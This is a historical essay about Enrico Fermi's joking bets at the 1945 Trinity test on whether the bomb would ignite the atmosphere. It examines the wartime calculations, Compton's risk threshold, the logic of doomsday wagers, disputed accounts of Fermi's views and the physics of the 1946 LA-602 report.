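# Fermi's Trinity bets on igniting the atmosphere and scientists' attitudes to tail risk

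## The fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1945

Shortly before the first nuclear weapon test on 16 July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

Trinity was the code name for the test of a plutonium bomb on a steel tower in the New Mexico desert. It followed three years of work by the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The bomb's designers worked under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, a laboratory in the north of the state. Fermi, one of the most eminent people there, headed a division. He had started up the world's first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. The bomb exploded with the force of roughly 25,000 tons of TNT, and the air did not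 ignite.

"Ignite" has a special meaning here. An ordinary fire is a chemical reaction with oxygen, and it leaves atomic nuclei as they were. The scientists had worried about a nuclear reaction in the air itself, one that would spread by its own heat. The Trinity bomb got its energy from fission, in which heavy nuclei such as those of plutonium split into lighter ones. In fusion, light nuclei join to make heavier ones, as hydrogen does in the sun. (People at Los Alamos spoke of "thermonuclear" reactions; Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, trace the word "fusion", in this sense, only to 1950.)

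All nuclei carry a positive electric charge and so repel each other, and in ordinary air they never get close enough to fuse. In a hot enough gas, a few collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion and react, which releases energy. If that energy heats the surrounding gas faster than the gas can lose it, more nuclei react and the process spreads. Otherwise, the process dies out. A fission bomb is hot enough to raise the question of whether such a process could spread through air, and the answer depends on which of the two rates is larger.

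Today people would describe the possibility of a bomb test destroying the world as a tail risk, meaning a very unlikely outcome so harmful that it can still matter to a decision. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve.

### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

The idea that a fission bomb could start fusion came from Fermi. He suggested it to the physicist Edward Teller at Columbia University. Teller's memoirs date this to the fall of 1941, though Chadwick and Reed also print a wartime letter that dates Fermi's first discussions of the idea to 1939. Teller was skeptical at first, but then spent a decade trying to build a fusion bomb, which the scientists called the "Super".

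In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. By the traditional account, the group dealt with the fission bomb quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. Teller proposed exploding a fission bomb next to a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, so that the heat would set off fusion in it. This raised the question of what the same heat would do to the air.

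Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the sun and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the exchange in a 1991 interview. The science writer John Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. As Bethe remembered it, Teller came into the office and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller wanted to know whether two nitrogen nuclei could collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a large amount of energy. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapor.

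Oppenheimer took the danger seriously. According to Bethe, he called it "a terrible possibility". He went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on vacation at a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) says he made this trip from Los Alamos in July 1943, but he actually came from Berkeley in the summer of 1942. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton later recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that further experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction would not occur in the air. They did not stop the project in the meantime.

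While Oppenheimer was traveling, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other at all under the conditions of a bomb, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Their charges roughly explain why. A deuterium nucleus contains one proton and a nitrogen nucleus seven, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance. Bethe also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, according to a 1982 interview reported by Nautilus, in which he said that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". By Bethe's account, Teller was convinced very quickly, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned.

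According to Bethe, the group thought in 1942 that a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium quite easily, and only later learned how hard this is. Their early belief makes the alarm easier to understand, since igniting nitrogen would have seemed less far-fetched to them than it does now.

A cruder version of the fear reached the German leadership in the same year. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction would certainly stop once it had started, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the prospect but sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. According to Nautilus, the German project languished because its physicists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

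### What the scientists had worked out before the test

After Bethe's 1942 estimate, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, which opened in 1943. Bethe said in 1991 that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers" that showed in detail why the atmosphere could not catch fire and settled the question. Time's *The Work of Many Men* reported a similar account from Teller, in which Konopinski proved that a thermonuclear reaction on Earth "could not spread under any circumstances". In Teller's account, this happened between the founding of Los Alamos and the bombing of Hiroshima.

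These are recollections, and little documentary evidence supports them. The calculation now usually cited is in LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, but popular accounts often treat it as the study that cleared the test. Nautilus, for instance, discusses it between Bethe's objections and the public scare of 1959 without saying when it was written, so a reader could easily take it for a wartime document.

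Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently produced an earlier, unpublished paper on the subject in 1943. He has seen only references to it, as LA-001, and finds even the number suspicious because it is so close to that of another early Los Alamos document, LA-1. He thinks the reasoning before Trinity probably resembled that of LA-602. The project's official technical history, written in 1947, calls the impossibility of ignition "assured by science and common sense", but it is little help in establishing the earlier reasoning because its author could draw on LA-602.

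The record shows that competent people studied the problem at least twice before July 1945, in 1942 and again at Los Alamos, and those who took part remembered the answer as a firm no. It is unclear how large a safety margin they had found by then, or what assumptions it relied on. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they conclude that the scientists could not strictly rule out ignition.

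Teller made a similar point in a letter to Fermi about the Super on 31 October 1945. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of it detonating the atmosphere, but that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first test, "because our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Of the surviving statements that compare the danger before and after Trinity, this is the closest in time to the test, and it comes from the man who had raised the question. Wellerstein, who quotes the letter on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, suspects that Teller, who was promoting the Super, played up the earlier uncertainty to make his present certainty look stronger. That seems a fair suspicion, but the remark about extrapolation is plausible on its own terms, since nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before Trinity.

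Bethe told Horgan that he had not thought about the atmosphere as he watched the test, and agreed that he had been completely certain it would not ignite. His one worry was that the initiator, a small component he had helped design to start the chain reaction, might not work. There is no reason to doubt that this was his state of mind, but he was speaking 46 years later, after several rounds of public argument, and in the same interview he placed a 1959 event in about 1947. Wellerstein, in a comment reprinted in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, guesses that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down both the effort that went into it and the concern that lingered in 1945.

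### Compton's threshold

According to Bethe, Compton was the one who still considered the question open. Oppenheimer had told Compton about the danger in person, and Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations that answered it.

Compton's version became public on 8 March 1959, when *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck based on an interview with him. Compton called the ignition of the air or the oceans the ultimate catastrophe, and said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it. Buck reported that he had decided the work should not go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million. The calculation then gave a slightly lower figure, and the project continued.

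Some accounts misstate the number. Horgan writes in both of his articles that Compton approved the test at odds slightly less than "one in three million". Buck's article gives three in a million, or about one in 333,000, so Horgan's figure is nine times smaller.

Few people seem to have objected to Buck's story in 1959. In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley retold it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that the danger might be real. Bethe replied in the same journal in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." *Nautilus* notes that many of Compton's quotations in the interview repeat almost word for word what he had written in his memoir three years before the interview, which raises doubts about how much of a conversation took place.

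The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), concluded instead from the same evidence that Compton did say it. As far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct Buck. Kent reasons that a scientist whom a national magazine had wrongly described as gambling with the future of humanity would surely have wanted to, and could easily have done so. He agrees with Bethe, though, that the number has no basis, since LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe through an intermediary in April 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. In 1976 Bethe had attributed the mistake to Buck. Both times he denied that anyone had calculated such a chance, and nothing in the record contradicts him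 on that.

If Compton did say it, he meant the number both as an estimate of the risk, which was baseless, and as a judgment about how much risk of ending the world one may accept to get an atomic bomb in wartime. That judgment can be examined even if the true risk was zero. Kent asks whether people would find that level of risk acceptable.

Kent multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. He did this for particle colliders, using the six billion people alive when he wrote. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. (The garbled odds of one in three million would give fewer than 800.) Kent argues that we should regard such a gamble as at least as bad as an action certain to kill that many people, and probably as worse, because a society has reason to be especially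 averse to losing everyone at once.

Seven thousand certain deaths would be unacceptable for a physics experiment. Kent guesses that most people would tolerate about ten at most. The Manhattan Project is harder to judge, because its bombs killed at least 150,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and its leaders believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany. Someone who accepted those stakes might also have accepted 7,000 more deaths. Kent allows that the benefits of an action can justify a risk of this kind, but he insists that they cannot make it negligible, and that scientists should not decide whether to accept it by their private standards.

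The figure of 7,000 also leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Kent's deliberately crude estimate of their number assumes that about ten billion people are alive at any time, that each lives a hundred years, and that humanity lasts for the billion years or so that the Earth has left. On those assumptions, the end of the world would mean the loss of about 10^17 lives, and a three-in-a-million chance of it would mean an expected loss of 300 billion. People disagree about whether lives that never begin should count as deaths do, and Kent concedes that it is hard even to say who would bear the loss.

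## Fermi's wagers at the test site, July 1945

On 5 July 1945 Oppenheimer telegraphed Compton that any time after the 15th would suit for "our fishing trip", meaning the test, though the weather might delay it by several days (quoted in *Los Alamos*, Atomic Archive's history of the wartime laboratory). There was little room for delay because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, and needed to know whether the United States had a working bomb. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, therefore ordered the test for 16 July, according to the Los Alamos historian Carr (2021) in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*.

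Groves reached the base camp, about ten miles from the bomb, on Sunday 15 July. He came with Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee. Conant's account of the night, written two days later, is in the National Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*. After dinner Oppenheimer and a few others, including the physicist Isidor Rabi and George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who headed the explosives division, briefed the visitors informally. Conant found the mood "a bit tense", though everyone seemed confident that the bomb would explode.

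Some of the people who had built the bomb were less sure. It used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and a trial without plutonium at Los Alamos on 14 July had suggested that the squeeze would be too weak. Bethe went through the data and concluded that the bomb would probably work. But at a meeting shortly before the test he went over everything the scientists still did not know, and the physicist Frederick Reines came away feeling that "we didn't know anything".

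High wind kept Conant awake from about 10:30 p.m., and after 1 a.m. it poured for about an hour. Rain was dangerous because it could concentrate radioactive debris on a small area. Groves and Oppenheimer spent much of the night at the control bunker, 10,000 yards south of the tower, stepping outside every few minutes to look at the sky. They moved the shot from 4 a.m. to 5:30. A favorable forecast came at 4:45, and Groves returned to base camp so that he and Oppenheimer would not be in the same place if something went wrong.

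### What the witnesses reported

The fullest account of Fermi's wagers is in Groves's 1962 memoir. Slashdot's *What Eyewitnesses Remembered About the World's First Atomic Bomb Explosion in 1945* (2025) quotes the passage, which the writer Garrett Graff included in an oral history of the bomb. Groves recalled being "a bit annoyed" when Fermi "suddenly offered to take wagers from his fellow scientists" on whether the bomb would ignite the air and, if so, whether that would "merely destroy New Mexico or destroy the world". Fermi had also remarked that it made no difference whether the bomb went off, because the experiment would still have been worthwhile if it failed and proved that an atomic explosion was not possible.

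Groves later decided that this talk had calmed people at the base camp, and that Fermi had meant it to. The second claim is a guess about Fermi's motive, but his remark about failure gives it some support. Most of the anxiety that night was about a dud, and Fermi joked about that along with the end of the world. He died in 1954, so by 1962 nobody could ask him what he had meant.

Accounts differ on where he made the offer. *The Trinity Test*, a history page by the US Department of Energy, places it at the control bunker, while Groves and Oppenheimer were discussing the rain. Groves, however, wrote of its effect on people at base camp. Fermi wrote in *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945* that he was at base camp for the explosion (Carr places him at the bunker, which must be a mistake). If Groves heard the offer at base camp, it was probably on Sunday evening or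 in the last half hour before the shot, since he was at the bunker for most of the time in between.

Fermi's short account does not mention wagers or ignition. Little follows from this omission, because he was recording what he saw and measured from the flash onward, including his well-known estimate of the bomb's power from the drift of falling paper scraps. He also said little at home. His wife Laura, quoted in the laboratory history on the Federation of American Scientists' site, remembered only his saying that for the first time in his life he had not felt safe to drive.

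Conant's notes are the best evidence because he wrote them on 17 July 1945, the day after the test. He described atmospheric ignition as something "once discussed as a possibility and jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". He did not name Fermi or mention a bet, and he was lying near Groves and Rabi, so someone other than Fermi may have made the joke. But the notes show that people at base camp were joking about the subject just before the bomb went off.

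Bethe's version, in the 1991 interview that Horgan published, is simpler than Groves's and leaves out New Mexico. Bethe said that Fermi "of course, didn't believe that this was possible", and proposed a bet on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire "just to relieve the tension". He thought that "maybe a few people took that bet", which sounds like hearsay. Bethe agreed with Groves about the motive, but he may have been influenced by Groves's memoir, which had been in print for 29 years. Bethe was a better judge than Groves of what Fermi thought about the physics.

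According to *Day of Trinity*, a 1966 book by the journalist Lansing Lamont, Fermi's talk scared some of the guards into asking to leave their posts, which enraged Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test. Many retellings repeat this story. In his 1975 memoir, Bainbridge wrote that his own "personal nightmare" was that the bomb would fail to go off and that he, as head of the test, would have to go to the tower first to find out why. If Lamont's story is true, the guards took the joke differently from the physicists because they had only Fermi's tone of voice to go by and didn't know that Bethe and Konopinski had studied the question.

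The historian James Hershberg, interviewed for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Enormous Uncertainties*, says that Fermi "supposedly" took bets, which is perhaps a little too cautious. Fermi very probably did make some such offer, since Groves was there and remembered being annoyed, and Conant's notes confirm the joking. The exact wording is less certain because the two-part version comes from Groves's memory 17 years later. Neither Groves nor Bethe mentioned a stake, any odds or the name of anyone who accepted.

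### The other bets

Fermi's offer is easily confused with the yield pool, a separate bet among the scientists on how powerful the explosion would be. Most of them guessed low. Norman Ramsey supposedly chose zero, Oppenheimer reputedly 200 tons of TNT, and Kistiakowsky about 1,000. Teller chose 45,000. Conant considered 4,400 but never entered. Rabi won with 18,000 tons, and would still win under the modern estimate of about 25,000.

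According to the laboratory history, Rabi entered late and chose 18,000 only because the low numbers were taken. But the physicist Joseph Hirschfelder believed that Rabi had trusted the theorists' calculations, according to an oral history excerpted in *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (Graff, 2025). If the laboratory history is right, we can infer little about Rabi's expectations even from his winning entry.

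Oppenheimer also had a private bet with Kistiakowsky. After the discouraging trial on 14 July, Kistiakowsky bet him a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would work. Oppenheimer's bet on failure probably does not reflect his considered forecast, since Kistiakowsky proposed the wager to calm him down. When the bomb went off, Kistiakowsky slapped him on the back and asked for his ten dollars. Oppenheimer could not pay him then, but later gave him a signed bill.

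### Why the wager reveals no probability

Kistiakowsky's bet with Oppenheimer is a rough measure of belief, since both men expected to be alive to settle it. Kistiakowsky remembered risking six or seven hundred dollars to win ten. If the stake was $650 and he cared only about the money, the bet made sense for him only if he put the chance of success above 650/660, or about 98.5 percent. Oppenheimer's side made sense if he thought failure was at least 1.5 percent likely.

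Suppose someone at base camp had bet $1 on ignition against Fermi's $100. If the chance of ignition is *p*, the bettor's expected gain on paper is 100*p* − (1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/101. Someone who took the bet for the money would apparently have to believe the risk was about one percent or more.

But the winner could never have spent the $100. If the reaction destroyed the world, nobody would be left to pay or collect. If it destroyed only New Mexico, the people at base camp would still be dead, and so would the families at Los Alamos who might have inherited the claim. The prize is therefore worth nothing, so the 100*p* term drops out and the expected gain becomes −(1 − *p*). This is a loss for every *p* below 1, so even a physicist who thought disaster 90 percent likely would have had no financial reason to bet on it.

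Someone who bets against ignition, on the other hand, collects if the test goes well and never has to pay if it goes badly. Fermi could have offered a million to one against the end of the world without risking any money, whether he thought the chance was zero or one in ten. So it does not matter much that no witness recorded his odds, because we could not have inferred his beliefs from them.

Nobody in New Mexico could have collected on the second half of the wager either, which was whether the explosion would destroy only the state or the whole world. If two colleagues in Chicago had made that bet, the one who picked New Mexico could have collected if only the state had been destroyed.

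A better bet on doomsday would pay the pessimist in advance. The optimist hands over $10 now, and the pessimist returns $11 if the world survives. The pessimist comes out ahead on average if the chance of disaster is more than 1/11. However, the pessimist needs time to enjoy the money, and could not have spent it at base camp in the middle of the night.

Fermi's joking offer to take bets doesn't show how likely he thought it was that the air would ignite, since he could have made it whether he was certain it could not or still had some doubt. Any estimate of his would have to come from something else he said.

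### The ten percent figure

Several writers report that Fermi put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at ten percent. The figure circulates mainly through *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), a book by Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers. According to a source of Ellsberg's, Fermi said before the test that ignition would be a miracle, and added, "I reckon the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent." *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about the book, repeats the remark.

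Jason Matheny, who then directed CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, told the news site Axios that "by one account", which he did not name, Fermi had put the probability as high as ten percent. In 2025, CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* stated as fact that Fermi "privately" put the chance of global ruin at about ten percent on the day of the test, and added that he offered bets "at fixed odds". Both versions leave out the miracle, which makes Fermi's remark read like a risk assessment rather than a joke.

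These retellings therefore trace back to a book published 72 years after Trinity, and none of them names the source behind it. No known witness supports the number. Groves gave no figure, Conant recorded only joking, and Bethe was sure that Fermi thought ignition impossible.

The physicist Leo Szilard recalled a conversation in 1939 in which Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi answered ten percent, and Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Someone may have moved the ten percent figure from that story to the Trinity one, or Fermi may have liked to put unlikely things at ten percent. Both explanations are guesses.

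Ellsberg's broader argument does not depend on the number. He maintains that Fermi never accepted Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. He also had some testimony about the general mood from David Hawkins, the Manhattan Project's official historian, who told him that before the first explosions the scientists never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. Hawkins added that the experimentalists would in any case have known that a calculation can be wrong or leave something out. Wellerstein, in the comment that Horgan reprinted, does not accept Ellsberg's whole argument, but he thinks it shows that scientists in 1945 could not dismiss the idea as nonsense so easily as Bethe later did. CounterPunch also quotes Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), in which Fermi finds ignition unlikely but worries about undiscovered phenomena at such extreme heat. That worry is consistent with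 everything the witnesses reported and does not involve a specific probability.

Fermi did give a serious warning that night, according to the magazine Distillations. During the storm he told Oppenheimer, "There could be catastrophe." The quote comes in a passage about thunderstorms and the danger of fallout over New Mexico, so it doesn't prove that he feared for the planet.

### Conant at the flash

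At 5:30 Conant was lying on a tarpaulin, facing away from the tower with his eyes open. He expected a quick, bright flash. Instead, white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. His "instantaneous reaction was that something had gone wrong" and that the atmosphere had ignited. Then he rolled over and saw the fireball through his dark glass.

Conant had some reason for the thought. The test produced far more light than the theorists had predicted, and Bainbridge later said this was the one thing they had got wrong by a large factor. Conant was seeing one calculation fail minutes after someone had reminded him of another, that the atmosphere would not ignite. As a chemist, he had to take the nuclear physics on trust.

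In Graff's oral history, even Emilio Segrè, a nuclear physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, recalls wondering at the flash whether the atmosphere was catching fire, "although I knew that that possibility had been carefully considered and ruled out". The metallurgist Cyril Smith had a vaguer thought, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Trinity Test Eyewitnesses* records as "a momentary question as to whether we had done more than we intended". He may have meant only that the explosion was bigger than he expected.

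These men's reactions are hard to square with Bethe's view that the question was completely closed, although a second of fright is not an estimate of risk and none of them had tried to stop the test. The question was closed for Bethe, who had done the first calculation himself, but others had accepted his answer without working it out. CNM's *Testing the Bomb* quotes Bainbridge as saying, "We all put our faith in Bethe." Segrè had asked his colleagues whether they were absolutely sure. They told him they were, but he remained afraid because in his experience "you calculate everything, and then something happens that you never dreamed of".

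## The LA-602 calculation of 1946 and later checks

Eight months after Trinity, the physicist Percy Bridgman raised much the same worry as Segrè. The Navy planned to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that summer, at least one of them underwater, in a series of tests called Operation Crossroads. Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on matter at high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that nobody, however clever, could imagine everything that might happen so far beyond past experience, and that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak.

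Bridgman did not really expect the ocean to explode. He was more worried that scientists would seem cavalier about such a risk and the public would later learn that their argument had been flimsy. People might then turn against science in general, he wrote, and suppress "all scientific freedom". Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves on 13 March 1946. There is no clear sign that it changed the plans for the tests.

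Bethe (1946) gave the public an answer two days later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, which takes up much of the heat, so the air or water around the bomb reaches only about a million degrees. The center of an ordinary star, by his figures, is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the reactions need millions of years to use up their fuel. They can keep the sun hot only because its radiation escapes so slowly. Around a bomb, the radiation gets away almost at once. Bethe estimated that even at 20 million degrees the most probable reactions would fail to make up for this loss by a factor of at least 10^26. (The online reprint has lost the superscript and reads "1,026".)

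Bethe denied that this involved much extrapolation, but his denial is hard to reconcile with what Teller had written to Fermi five months earlier. Bethe argued that the nuclei near a bomb move more slowly than those in laboratory experiments, and that theory was reliable at those lower energies. He warned that it was much less reliable at higher energies, where new phenomena were certain to appear. He expected future bombs to be safe too, but called a detailed calculation "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

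Vice Admiral William Blandy, who commanded Crossroads, was breezier. According to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, he promised in a speech that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas, and added, "It will not destroy gravity." The Navy exploded its underwater bomb on 25 July, and LA-602 is dated 14 August. Bridgman's letter may have prompted Los Alamos to write the report, but the report came too late to clear the test he was worried about and deals mainly with air.

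### Why nitrogen was the danger

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast very hot air would lose energy with how fast fusion would supply it. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Because much of the physics was uncertain, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" at every questionable point, so that if even the exaggerated reaction died out, the real one would too.

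Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, and LA-602 calls reactions between two nitrogen nuclei the "most to be feared". Oxygen, carbon and argon nuclei are much more stable, so their reactions would release little energy. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but a huge explosion could raise clouds of steam from the oceans. LA-602 therefore also examines reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen, and finds that they could not add much energy.

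Two nitrogen nuclei can merge and break up again in several ways. LA-602 assumes that they always produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts). Burning a carbon atom in oxygen releases only about four electronvolts. Two nitrogen nuclei that stayed merged would release more energy than LA-602 assumes, but this happens rarely, and the extra energy leaves as gamma rays that do not heat the air.

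LA-602 also needed a figure for how often nitrogen nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective area that one nucleus presents as a target to another. The unit is the barn, 10^-24 square centimeters, roughly the area of a large nucleus seen face on. Nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, so LA-602 used 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that any two nuclei that touch will react. This looks high compared with the measurements then available for nitrogen struck by neutrons or alpha particles, which reached only about an eighth of a barn.

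Repulsion usually keeps slow nuclei from touching. LA-602 therefore gives the calculation twice, once with a cross section of 2 barns at every speed and once with a smaller cross section for slower collisions. In the second version, slow nuclei could react only by quantum tunneling, which occasionally lets a particle through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. At very high temperatures the two versions give the same answer, because most of the nuclei are fast enough to touch.

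### Gains and losses

The energy that each nitrogen nucleus gains per second from fusion is:

gain = ½ × *N* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*

*N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10^19. *σ* is the cross section, *v* is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy released by each reaction, 17.7 MeV. The equation includes a factor of one half because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

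Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies. The critical temperature in LA-602 is 10 MeV, or about 116 billion kelvin, which is thousands of times hotter than the center of the sun. At this temperature, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 6 percent of the speed of light, and the formula gives an energy gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

The energy is lost in two steps. At these temperatures the air consists of bare nuclei and free electrons, and the nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons in collisions. The electrons then swerve as they fly past the nuclei and, like any charged particle that swerves, give off radiation, in this case mostly x-rays and gamma rays. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to it, so it carries the energy away.

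To find the rate of energy loss, LA-602 calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it from the nuclei. The electrons are much cooler than the nuclei, because a heavy particle passes energy to a very light one slowly. LA-602 assumed that all the energy from fusion went to the nuclei first. This was another exaggeration, since any energy that went straight to the electrons would have radiated away sooner.

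In moderately hot air, few nuclei get close enough to react, and the energy loss far exceeds the gain. As the temperature rises, more nuclei react and the gain gets closer to the loss. The safety factor, the ratio of loss to gain, falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, where each nucleus would lose about 2.1 million MeV per second and gain 1.3 million. The abstract calls this decline the only "disquieting feature" of the result.

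A safety factor of 1.6 is thin, because it would disappear if the true gain were 60 percent higher than LA-602 assumed. The calculation also deals with energies at which Bethe himself said physicists should be cautious about extrapolating. The values in LA-602 were meant to err only on the high side, and Wiescher thinks its crude estimate of the reaction rate was most likely a reliable upper limit. The report still called for a measurement of the cross section, although it described temperatures near 10 MeV as hardly possible.

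They had another reason to think the reaction would die out. Radiation escapes a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a large one it collides with hot electrons on the way out and picks up energy from them, which cools the air further. This effect, a form of Compton scattering, grows stronger as the fireball grows, so a reaction that began to spread would lose energy faster and faster. They expected it to stop the reaction within a few hundred meters.

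A fireball large enough to trap its radiation, as the sun does, would not sustain the reaction either. At such a temperature, the radiation in even empty space holds an enormous amount of energy, and the calculated energy from fusion in air falls short of supplying it by many orders of magnitude.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The calculation so far assumes that the air is already hot. A bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to 10 MeV, because the fast particles from the reaction would otherwise escape the hot region and lose their energy to cold air. LA-602 puts the minimum at a sphere 57 meters in radius, about the distance an alpha particle would travel before losing its energy.

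Such a sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic meters and contains about 4 × 10^31 nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus has 15 MeV of kinetic energy (one and a half times the temperature), so heating the nuclei alone takes about 6 × 10^32 MeV, or about 10^20 joules. The sphere's roughly 3 × 10^32 electrons would also need energy.

Trinity released about 10^14 joules, and heating the sphere would take a million times that much energy. Most of a fission bomb's energy escapes as radiation. The authors estimated that at most 1 percent could heat the air to such a temperature, so heating the sphere would take a hundred million Trinity bombs.

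*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961) gives the energy of one kilogram of fully fissioned uranium-235 as 17,000 tons of TNT. At that rate, supplying the sphere's energy would take about 1,350 metric tons of uranium if all the energy went into the air, and a hundred times as much if only 1 percent did. Trinity's core held about six kilograms of plutonium.

LA-602 says that Teller's Super might be more dangerous for its size, because burning deuterium loses less of its energy as radiation. By Hawkins's figures, about 270 metric tons of deuterium would supply the necessary energy if none were wasted. As a liquid, that much deuterium would occupy roughly 1,700 cubic meters, consistent with the abstract's statement that a dangerous bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. The largest bomb ever exploded, in the Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961, released less than a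 four-hundredth of the necessary energy.

Trinity looks safe because of this part of the argument. The safety factor of 1.6 applies to air more than 100,000 times hotter than Bethe's estimate for the surroundings of a bomb, so it doesn't measure how close the July 1945 test came to igniting the atmosphere. To ignite the air, the bomb would have had to heat a vast volume to a temperature far higher than it could produce, and even then the air should have lost energy faster than the reactions produced it.

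### The closing lines

The abstract states that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", a line quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and concludes that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

LA-602 was more cautious on its last page of text. It had treated the reaction as a simple flat wave moving through the air, and it conceded a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. (People usually quote the phrase this way, but Kent has "distant probability", which fits the legible letters in the scanned report better.) The report added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might do catastrophic damage around the world through shock and radioactive contamination. It concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen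 reaction to spread, but called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment.

LA-602 concludes that igniting the atmosphere is impossible if its calculation describes the air correctly, but its closing lines allow that it might not. This is a greater worry for the Super than for Trinity, because a more complicated kind of burning would still need something to start it, and a fission bomb supplies at most a millionth of the heat in the paper's example.

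### What LA-602 can tell us about July 1945

Fermi could not have read LA-602 before Trinity, but he could have followed the same reasoning. In 1938, Gamow and Teller had worked out how to calculate reaction rates in hot gases for stars, and the theory of bremsstrahlung was also familiar. But LA-602 does not show which numbers anyone had in July 1945, or whether Fermi had checked them.

The gaps in LA-602 are better evidence of what Fermi knew at Trinity. They confirm that he could not have known from experiment how readily nitrogen reacts, whatever he thought of the theory. By the time of the report, physicists also knew that several atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

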